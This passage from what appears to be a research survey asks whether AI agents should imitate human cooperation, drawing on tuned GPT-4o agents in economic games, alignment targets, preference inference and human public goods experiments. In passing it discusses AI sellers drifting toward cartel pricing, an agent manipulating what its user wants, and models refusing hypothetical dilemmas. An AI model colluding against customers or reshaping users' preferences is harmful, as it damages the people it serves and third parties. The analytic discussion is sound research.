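The moral agent is harder to judge. In five of the six prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, and the moral agent behaved almost exactly as untuned GPT-4o did. In the sixth, mutual cooperation pays 45 each and mutual defection pays 15 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. The total is therefore highest when one player exploits the other, at 100 rather than 90. Under the moral formula, with $k = 0.5$ and the beliefs used in training, the best choices by a narrow margin are to defect first, defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. A variant of the moral agent, tuned without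 wording about its identity, made these choices in nearly every session. The main version cooperated first 90% of the time and then gave mixed answers. Few people would call the formula's optimal choices cooperative, though they maximise a player's expected payoff before the player knows who moves first.

Both agents acted against their own formulas in the new games. A selfish player never returns a share in the trust game, yet the self-interested agent returned one more often than people did. In the most unequal ultimatum game, the choice was between accepting 15 points and rejecting the offer for 10. Accepting was the right choice under both formulas. People accepted 81% of the time, the moral agent 2% of the time and the self-interested agent never.

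The prisoner's dilemmas may also be an unusually easy test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that such famous games are probably in models' training data, and that models' behaviour in them may not carry over to more complex settings.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then gave the agents moral dilemmas from a 2016 study of self-driving cars. In one, a car can save 20 pedestrians by sacrificing its passengers, the respondent and a family member. People rated saving more lives as fairly appropriate (60 out of 100), but they were less willing to buy a car that would do this (about 27) than one that protected its passengers (46). This is a social dilemma, since each buyer wants other people to drive the cars that sacrifice their passengers.

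None of the models showed this reversal. The moral agent's willingness to buy the life-saving car was about 66 whether the other passenger was a relative or a colleague. The self-interested agent's was 88 with a colleague and 20 with a relative. This difference seems self-interested, but a self-interested buyer would also want the protective car for a relative, and the agent's willingness to buy it was 0. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers had to tell them that the scenarios were hypothetical. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's earlier safety training may have shaped the answers.

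In the pricing test, two copies of an agent acted as rival sellers for 300 rounds. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. The researchers ran each pairing three times with a prompt that stressed long-run profit and three times with one that pointed out the benefits of undercutting. These were the average prices over the last 20 rounds:

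| Agents | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least, which is good for customers. The formula for Kantian preferences suggests that they should push prices up, although Lu and colleagues see the agents' below-equilibrium price as consistent with them. A seller who assumes the other will charge the same price expects to earn the most at the monopoly price. Two sellers who followed the formula exactly, with $k = 0.5$, would settle at about 1.71 in a single round. The agents' low prices must therefore have some other source, which would be hard to identify with only three runs for each prompt.

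Here the best outcome for the sellers as a group is a cartel. A standard of joint welfare has to specify whose welfare counts, and if it leaves out the customers, better cooperation makes them worse off. Dafoe and colleagues list collusion, exclusion and coercion among the dangers of their own programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in this field, also accepts that more cooperatively intelligent systems might gain abilities that could harm others.

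### Who sets the moral weight?

An agent that cooperates whatever its partner does can be exploited. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, *homo moralis* cooperates this way if $k$ is above 1/2, so a partner who knows this can defect and get a payoff of 5 every time. The tuned moral agent is harder to exploit because it rarely cooperates after its partner defects, but it still takes a risk whenever it moves first.

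Taking the risk of cooperating first sometimes earns more than defecting. In the game where mutual cooperation is worth 75 points each, 40% of the human participants returned cooperation even though defecting would have earned them 90. Against them, opening with cooperation earns an average of 36 points and opening with defection about 31. Where mutual cooperation was worth only 55, just 20% returned it, and the averages are 19 and 24. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found a similar loss among language models of that year, which all cooperated more and earned lower relative payoffs when a social dilemma had a moral setting. A later section covers experiments with human partners that show how often people take advantage of cooperative agents.

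Someone also has to choose the formula's $k$. Lu and colleagues chose 0.5 to give the two parts equal weight. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated a value of 0.10 for their human participants, using a model that also allowed for envy and guilt, but neither their estimate nor Lu and colleagues' choice shows what the weight should be.

Letting the people whom the agents represent choose $k$ separately would not work either. Suppose two clients each set $k$ for an agent that will play the simple prisoner's dilemma for them, and each agent knows the other's setting. If both clients choose 0.6, both agents cooperate and the clients get 3 each. If both choose 0, they get 1 each. If one chooses 0 and the other 0.6, the first gets 5 and the second gets nothing. The clients therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as their agents, and each does better by choosing 0. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between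 helping one individual to cooperate and planning for a whole population. A planner would choose a higher $k$ for both clients, but would need the authority to choose for them.

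## The case for doing what people want rather than what they do

If developers should not copy people's conduct and have no authority to impose a formula on them, they could build agents that do what people want. If a player in the centipede game stops at step 2 and later regrets it, that choice gives an agent no reason to stop there on the player's behalf. A larger group total is no reason to keep passing either, if the player thinks the final split is unfair. On this view, the goal is value alignment, and conduct matters only as evidence of what people want.

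### Six things an agent could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. Suppose Ann tells an AI agent to keep her garden green. The water comes from a well she shares with three neighbours, who have all agreed on a weekly limit that Ann usually exceeds.

| Target | What Ann's agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
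| Instructions | Pumps as much water as the garden can use | It takes her words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | Keeps the garden green without emptying the well | She may intend to cheat |
| Revealed preferences | Exceeds the limit, as she usually does | It copies her bad choices |
| Informed preferences | Pumps what she would choose if she knew the state of the well | She might still choose to cheat |
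| Interests | Secures the water she needs to live well | Her neighbours' water may be in her interest too |
| Values | Keeps to the limit, if that is what morality requires by her own or her society's standards | Someone must decide whose standards count |

Early writers on AI safety worried a great deal that AI systems would obey instructions too literally, often citing King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that this worry now looks unrealistic. A language model can already infer that a stray phone is more likely to belong to someone than a stray sweet wrapper, so nobody has to tell a cleaning robot which to throw away. But an agent that understands its user perfectly can still help that user cheat the neighbours.

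Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences also apply to behavioural alignment, since the two targets are nearly the same. People make choices that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. Some people want to restrict or hurt others. People who have always had little may learn to ask for little, and an agent guided by their choices would keep them deprived. Everyday choices reveal little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since someone can click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

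Informed preferences leave out choices that come from ignorance or poor reasoning, but a well-informed person can still be malicious. Interests are easier to agree on, because most people accept that health, shelter and education are good for them, but stealing may also be in someone's interest. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles, partly because a principle can combine the other targets. For example, an agent might follow a person's directions unless they harm someone else. He adds that studying what people do or believe isn't enough to find the right principles, because people could be mistaken.

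### Working back from behaviour to goals

Since behaviour is easier to observe than wants, researchers have tried to infer one from the other. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for the reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that best explains what someone did. It needs a model of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, in which the probability of a choice $c$ rises with the exponential of its expected utility:

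$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose someone defects in 73% of prisoner's dilemmas. The model fits if $\beta$ is 1 and the person values defecting 1 unit more than cooperating. It fits equally well if $\beta$ is 2 and the difference is half a unit. This ambiguity is harmless because the person prefers defecting either way. But the model also fits if $\beta$ is −1 and the person values cooperating 1 unit more, which would mean they tend to pick the option they like less. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, because the choices are consistent with either sign.

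The model also treats mistakes as random, while many human mistakes are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. If someone makes the same mistake every time, a program using this model will infer that they want the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes well beyond this model. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. If the person's behaviour is $\pi$, an observer knows only that

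$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce $\pi$ regardless. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they find three absurd pairs that do very well:

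- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

A short program can construct any of these pairs from a description of the behaviour. Every pair that fits also generates the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. We cannot use simplicity to tell a person's real goals from their exact opposite either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

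These proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also don't show that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and it might be just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. They point out that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person. Nobody has found a simple procedure that produces these judgements. The conjecture seems plausible, but these points don't prove it.

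Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently make such assumptions about each other, since they often agree on who is being irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. This makes sense of many errors, and it counts against the idea that someone is carefully pursuing the opposite of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this proposal, but they thought it extremely difficult to apply and objected that it equates human goals with those of evolution. The objection about evolution has less force if the assumption concerns only how people reason and not what their goals are.

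### One defection, three readings

Ben plays the simple prisoner's dilemma from the previous section once and defects. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent about to play for Ben could interpret his choice in at least three ways.

| Reading | What Ben wants | What his agent should do for him |
|---|---|---|
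| He is selfish | The highest payoff for himself | Defect |
| He expected defection | To cooperate with a partner who is likely to cooperate | Find out what the partner is likely to do |
| He misread the payoffs | The highest total for both | Cooperate, and explain the payoffs to him |

In the second reading, Ben would feel so guilty about exploiting a cooperator that the 5 points would be worth only 2 to him. If he thinks his partner has a 40% chance of cooperating, he expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so he defects. If the chance were 60%, he would expect 1.8 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting. An agent that learned the chance was 60% should therefore cooperate, even though Ben defected. In the third reading, Ben mixed up the two options and thought he was cooperating.

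An agent that copies Ben, or takes his choice as proof of selfishness, defects whether he is selfish, pessimistic or confused. Why he defects also matters to an agent that is playing against him and wants him to cooperate. A selfish Ben needs a penalty for defecting, a pessimistic Ben needs a promise he can believe, and a confused Ben needs an explanation.

More evidence, such as the experiments covered in a later section, can help separate these readings, but we still need a normative assumption. If Ben cooperates after someone explains the payoffs, concluding that he had wanted to cooperate all along means assuming that his choice after the explanation reflects his wishes better than his choice before it, and that the explanation didn't simply pressure him.

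### Preferences, roles and norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be the wrong target for a general assistant even if an agent could infer them correctly. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Ann may take a slow train instead of a fast one because of the fare or the view, and an agent needs to know which before it books her next trip. People also sometimes have no ranking between two options. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good.

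Preferences also change, and an agent can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if we judge a system by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish one that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. If Ann's agent persuaded her to like brown grass, it would satisfy her preferences without using any water.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For broader tasks, they propose standards that suit the system's role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them and may refuse to harm others. It still uses that person's preferences to work out how to help, but the standards define good help. Developers already do something similar when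 they train chatbots, because the people rating answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

Leibo and colleagues also start from norms. Their target is appropriateness, a community's shared sense of how to behave in a given setting. For example, a comedy-writing assistant may swear, but a kindergarten teaching assistant may not. Between strangers, appropriateness comes from norms, which are behaviours that a community conventionally encourages by showing approval or disapproval.

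Leibo and colleagues contrast their view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. The idea suggests that moral disagreements come from misunderstanding or too little thought. Leibo and colleagues think that some disagreements go deeper, and that societies survive them because courts, legislatures and everyday norms keep conflicts under control.

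What is appropriate can differ from both what people do and what they want. A person who finds a wallet full of money may want to keep it, but the appropriate thing to do is return it. An agent that followed such norms could cooperate better than one that copied people. But communities have also approved of terrible things. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that present-day expectations leave women with more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work. A community's current approval is therefore weaker support for a policy than the approval its members would give if they were informed and had thought it over.

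### What the affected parties would agree to

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that judge actions or rules by whether the people concerned would agree to them under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI agents should approximate such agreements. Gathering everyone to negotiate is usually too slow, so an agent would choose among faster methods. It could simulate the negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply an existing rule.

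On this account, a rule stands in for an agreement and saves people the effort of negotiating one. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, and all the neighbours have accepted invitations to a New Year's Eve party and agreed to a late night. An agent that understands what the rule is for would let the party go on, whereas one that knows only the rule would stop it.

Levine and colleagues offer one way of deciding how much thought a problem deserves. Let $x_m$ be the arrangement that method $m$ finds, $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ the gain to person $i$ compared with no cooperation, and $C(m,x_m)$ the cost of using the method. The agent picks the method that achieves

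$$\max_m\;\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right].$$

The product of the gains comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It favours arrangements that benefit everyone, because it falls to zero if anyone gains nothing.

One schedule for the two firms that share a machine is worth 9 to one firm and 3 to the other, a product of 27. The other schedule is worth 5 to each, a product of 25. An agent whose usual rule is to treat both firms equally picks the second. Simulating a negotiation would lead it to the first, but this is worthwhile only if the simulation uses up less than 2 units more than the rule does.

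The comparison depends on the units the agent uses to measure gains. If it counts one firm's gains in pence instead of pounds, the difference between the products rises from 2 to 200. The first schedule is still better, but the agent would now put a hundred times as much effort into finding it. A designer who uses this formula therefore has to measure everyone's gains and the effort of thinking on a common scale.

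The result also depends on what each party would get without an agreement. If two people are dividing £10 and would otherwise get nothing, the product of their gains is highest when each gets £5. If one of them would get £4 anyway, it is highest when that person gets £7 and the other gets £3. Some contractualists accept this influence of starting positions. *MoReBench* (2025) describes David Gauthier's version, in which self-interested people bargain from whatever positions they reached without disadvantaging others. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead follows Thomas Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. The person with £3 might well have grounds to reject this one. Levine and colleagues say that much of their approach would also work with a different formula, but someone still has to choose which formula to use.

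### A test with four models

To see whether language models could adjust their effort in this way, Levine and colleagues wrote 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. In the easy stories, the damage is serious and the reward is under $20. In the hard ones, Hank could get over a million dollars for something trivial, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the neighbour's lawn. The neighbour would presumably agree to that for a share of the money.

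The team used these stories to develop its prompts, then tested the prompts on 240 new cases about AI agents, half easy and half hard. In one case, an agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't reach the collaborator to ask. The researchers tested four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) with four kinds of prompt, and measured effort by the amount of text the models generated.

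| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Reasonably accurate | Lowest |
| Apply familiar rules | Nearly perfect | Poor | Low |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Highest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly perfect | Better than rules alone | In between |

Models that could choose their method tended to use rules in easy cases and negotiation more often in hard ones. Being able to choose helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

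This shows that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on unusual cases. It is much weaker evidence that the model works out what people would agree to, because the researchers set the correct answers themselves, which were to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. The negotiation prompt also told the models to seek mutual benefit and ignore other moral ideas, the same standard the researchers used to define a correct answer. Levine and colleagues call for more varied and representative cases. Asking the file's owner whether they would have agreed would be an even more informative test, since an agent that imagines consent too readily could do real harm.

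### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, and stated ideals are often cheap talk. People approve of more generous splits in the dictator game than the ones they make, and they approve of life-saving self-driving cars but are reluctant to buy them. A critic could argue that these choices reveal what people really want, and that an agent built on their stated ideals would spend its client's money on principles the client only professes.

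Organisations also agree more readily on words than on what to do. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the documents differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them.

One reply is that when people's words and conduct differ, conduct isn't automatically the better guide. A car buyer may sincerely want everyone to have the life-saving car and still refuse to be the only one who has it. Her purchase shows what she does when acting alone, but her statement may be better evidence of how she would vote on a rule for all cars. This reply supports common rules more than it supports generosity by a single agent, which should probably check with its client before giving money away.

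Researchers can also look for endorsement based on experience. Gabriel says people should continue to endorse principles once they have seen them in practice. By then they know what the principles require them to give up, so their approval means more than a survey answer given in advance.

### Disagreement

*Against Coercion* (2026) objects that humanity has no agreed list of values to train a model on. Gabriel accepts that reasonable people will keep disagreeing, and so looks for a fair way to choose principles. People might support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. They might ask what they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, an idea from John Rawls. Or they might combine their views, by voting or in some other way.

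All three approaches have problems. People agree most widely on rights not to suffer harm, but such rights only rule things out and don't give an agent anything to aim for. Rawls's method requires someone to work out what people would choose in a situation nobody has been in. Methods of combining views have to handle inconsistent preferences, and theorems show that no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement. These methods can also override people with a special claim. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

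Zhi-Xuan et al. and Leibo et al. would both reduce the problem by having many AI systems with different standards. The two firms can settle how to share their machine without first agreeing on what justice is. But outsiders affected by the arrangement, such as the firms' customers, may also need a say. Some systems also serve everyone at once. Leibo et al. admit that any decision about a shared system leaves some people unhappy, and they hope institutions will keep those people engaged.

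### Measuring what people would want

Informed preferences are hard to measure because they describe what someone would want in circumstances that may never arise. Asking people directly does not fully solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Values can also be vague. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that Gabriel's definition of values is hard to put into practice. They define values more narrowly, as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. If Ann keeps to the water limit only to avoid a quarrel, keeping to it is not one of her values in this sense, but it could be if she cares about treating her neighbours fairly.

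An agent often doesn't need a complete picture of an ideal Ann or Ben. It can correct one known mistake at a time, by showing Ben the payoffs or telling Ann how much water is left, and then ask again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. Both methods rely on assumptions about which choices best reflect people's wishes, but people can examine and dispute those assumptions.

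The group optimum is also hard to measure. In an experiment, the points show how much each outcome is supposed to be worth to each player. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find out how much the water matters to Ann and to each of her neighbours before calculating the best total. An agent that copies people does not need this information, but it will keep exceeding the limit as Ann does, even if she wishes she didn't.

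## How well people cooperate, and by what standard

The case for building agents that cooperate better than people depends on the assumption that people miss out on possible gains. Experimenters can test this because they set the payoffs and can calculate what the players could have earned. How far people fall short depends heavily on the rules of the game and on whether we compare them with equilibrium play or with the group optimum.

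### The public goods game

In the linear public goods game, four players each get 20 tokens and decide, without consulting each other, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. A player $i$ who contributes $g_i$ therefore earns

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j.$$

A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 back, so they lose 0.6 whatever the others do, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. In equilibrium nobody contributes, but the group as a whole earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

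| Contributions | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| Everyone contributes 10 | 26 | – | 104 |
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |

Players who all contribute half their tokens earn 26 each, which is 6 more than the 20 they would earn in equilibrium and 6 less than the 32 they would earn by contributing everything. The same result may therefore impress an economist who expected selfishness and disappoint a designer who hoped for 32. Average earnings are 20 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so the share of tokens that a group contributes is also the share of the possible gain that it gets.

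*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which each person always earned the most by contributing nothing. In the first rounds, people contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens on average. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. People therefore start about halfway between full contribution and the equilibrium of contributing nothing, and end up near the equilibrium.

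One explanation for falling contributions is that players gradually learn that free-riding earns them more. Another is that many players are conditional cooperators, who stop giving when others do. Suppose that in a group of four, three players each contribute what the other members gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and less than 1 by the seventh. The group ends up contributing almost nothing, as four selfish players would have from the start, even though three of its members were willing to match a generous group. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but we cannot tell from a falling average how much of the decline each accounts for.

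The decline is steeper in some experiments than in others. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) combined 27 studies covering 711 groups. Contributions were higher when each token paid more to each member, when the players could communicate, when the group stayed together and when the instructions framed the choice positively. Children contributed more than adults. Contributions were lower when players started with unequal amounts, when they had played before, and when the experimenter first asked them what they expected others to do.

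### Paying to punish

In 1992, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested what happens when people who share a resource can pay to punish each other. The same people met repeatedly without knowing when the experiment would end, so a selfish person might have punished others to benefit from their better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether people would punish without that incentive.

In Zurich, 112 students played the public goods game with 20 tokens. Some kept the same partners from round to round, and others joined a new group of strangers every round. All played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in varying order. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign one another points, each of which took away 10% of the recipient's earnings for the round. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten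 cost 30. Selfish players would never pay to punish strangers, so the option should have made no difference.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Strangers, no punishment | Strangers, punishment | Same partners, no punishment | Same partners, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Final round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players contributed much more when they could punish one another. In the last round, when partners stayed the same throughout, 82.5% of players contributed everything they had. In the equivalent round without punishment, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest of the group. In these fixed groups, someone who fell at least 14 tokens short of the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

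Punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished, so the results look worse when measured by earnings than by contributions. In the last round with the same partners, the higher contributions alone would have raised earnings by about 41%, but punishment used up about half of that gain, leaving roughly 20%. Players contributed far more than equilibrium predicts throughout the experiment, but among strangers, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it only in the last two rounds.

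### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. A punisher could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. These are the average contributions in six of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
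|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat and Boston behaved similarly until they could punish each other. Without punishment, Melbourne's students contributed the least of the 16 cities, but with it they contributed more than twice as much as students in Athens. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though the evidence was weak in some. It made no significant difference in the other five, including Muscat and Athens.

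The main reason seems to be that some people punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities people punished generous members as harshly as free-riders. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). Much of it looks like revenge, since people did more of it after being punished in the previous round. The researchers also consider other motives, such as resentment of people who make others look bad.

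Antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who are generous, was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of cheating on taxes, benefits and fares. This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it can't show that a weak rule of law causes antisocial punishment. The researchers chose students of similar age and background to make the cities comparable, so the students don't represent their countries' populations.

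The attitude survey also gives some idea of what behaviour people endorse. Residents rated how justified such cheating is, from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified). Country averages in the study ranged from 6.9 to 9.8, so even in the most tolerant country people leaned towards condemning it. Some of this condemnation may be only talk, but the ratings suggest that people in different places disagree less about free-riding than their contributions imply.

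### When the future matters

Most people deal with the same colleagues, neighbours and shopkeepers again and again, and this repetition changes which strategies are in equilibrium. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma from earlier (each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0), and after every round they play again with probability $\delta$. If a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout has an expected payoff of $3/(1-\delta)$, and defecting from the start has one of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if $\delta$ is 1/2 or more.

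Mutual cooperation is then both the best outcome for the group and an equilibrium. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. If a cautious player thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner always defects, cooperating is worthwhile only if $\delta$ is at least 0.6.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. Participants played a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner for each. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round, for one set of payoffs.

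| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly distinguish between a game that will probably end at once and one that will probably last. With experience, they learn to cooperate when cooperation can benefit them and to defect otherwise. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating is also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who is probably a different person.

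People don't always learn to cooperate with experience. Even where cooperation was an equilibrium and the better choice for a cautious player, only 63% of people cooperated in the first round of their fifteenth game. Much depends on how much a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. In two experiments with an 87.5% chance of another round, 86% of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game in one, but only about a third did in the other, where that loss was about ten times as large relative to what mutual cooperation added. These results are evidence against the assumption, often made by economists, that players will settle on the best equilibrium available.

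### Missing a shared target

People can also fail to coordinate when they face a common danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups would reach a target if everyone stood to lose by missing it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Six players each started with €40 and chose in each of ten rounds to give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

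A fair share is €20 each, and a little arithmetic shows what each player can expect to take home:

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives | The group falls €2 short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €2.0 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10.2 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €18.3 |

When the danger is 90%, everyone should want to reach the target, and no player gains by giving less than their share if the others give exactly theirs. But everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because one person cannot raise €120 alone. Most groups in the experiment missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the danger was 90%. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed it by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail because the players pay nearly the full amount and get no protection.

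When the danger is only 10%, the players as a group do best by keeping their money, so missing the target is not necessarily a failure of cooperation. Whether they should have paid anyway depends on how much the advertisement was worth to people outside the group.

Small changes to such a game can greatly increase or reduce cooperation. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, collective action is virtually assured when people know where a dangerous threshold lies but collapses when they don't. In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better if they could tell each other how they felt about their prospects. The messages encouraged cooperative players to keep going after a poor start, but had no effect on committed free-riders.

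### In defence of human habits

People often cooperate too little when judged by the group optimum, but the same habits that limit their cooperation also protect them from exploitation. Suppose a player in the public goods game is grouped with three people who never contribute. If the player gives 10 tokens in every round, they earn 14 a round instead of 20 and lose 60 tokens over ten rounds. A conditional cooperator who gives 10 in the first round and then matches the others loses only 6.

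Dal Bó and Fréchette's review suggests that most cooperation is conditional. Researchers have estimated people's strategies, or asked for them directly, in 17 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 15 of them, most players used one of three strategies: always defecting, cooperating until the first defection, or tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Unconditional cooperators made up at most 8% of players, except in one version with unusually favourable payoffs, where they made up 24%.

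Another defence is that habits which look mistaken in a laboratory may be sensible outside it. A participant who cooperates with a stranger for a single round gives up money for nothing, but in daily life it's often hard to tell whether one will meet a stranger again. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, cooperating once with a partner who also cooperates earns 2 points less than defecting. If the encounter lasts ten rounds and the partner stops cooperating after a betrayal, always defecting earns 14 points, while always cooperating earns 30. Cooperating therefore earns more on average whenever the chance that the encounter lasts ten rounds rather than one exceeds one in nine.

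The beginners in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data fit this account, since their opening moves were much the same however likely another round was. Punishing strangers may have a similar origin. Fehr and Gächter (2000) argue in *Fairness and Retaliation* that reciprocity, the tendency to reward kindness and punish unkindness, helps enforce contracts and social norms and makes collective action much easier. People with a reputation for retaliating may rarely have to do it.

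The defence of conditional cooperation is strongest when two people may meet again, because withholding cooperation then hurts only the person who deserves it. In a larger group, it also hurts the other cooperators, so a single free-rider can make cooperation collapse in a group of four. Conditional cooperation also doesn't raise contributions. If four people all start by giving 10 tokens and match each other, they will stay at 10, though each would be better off if they all gave 20.

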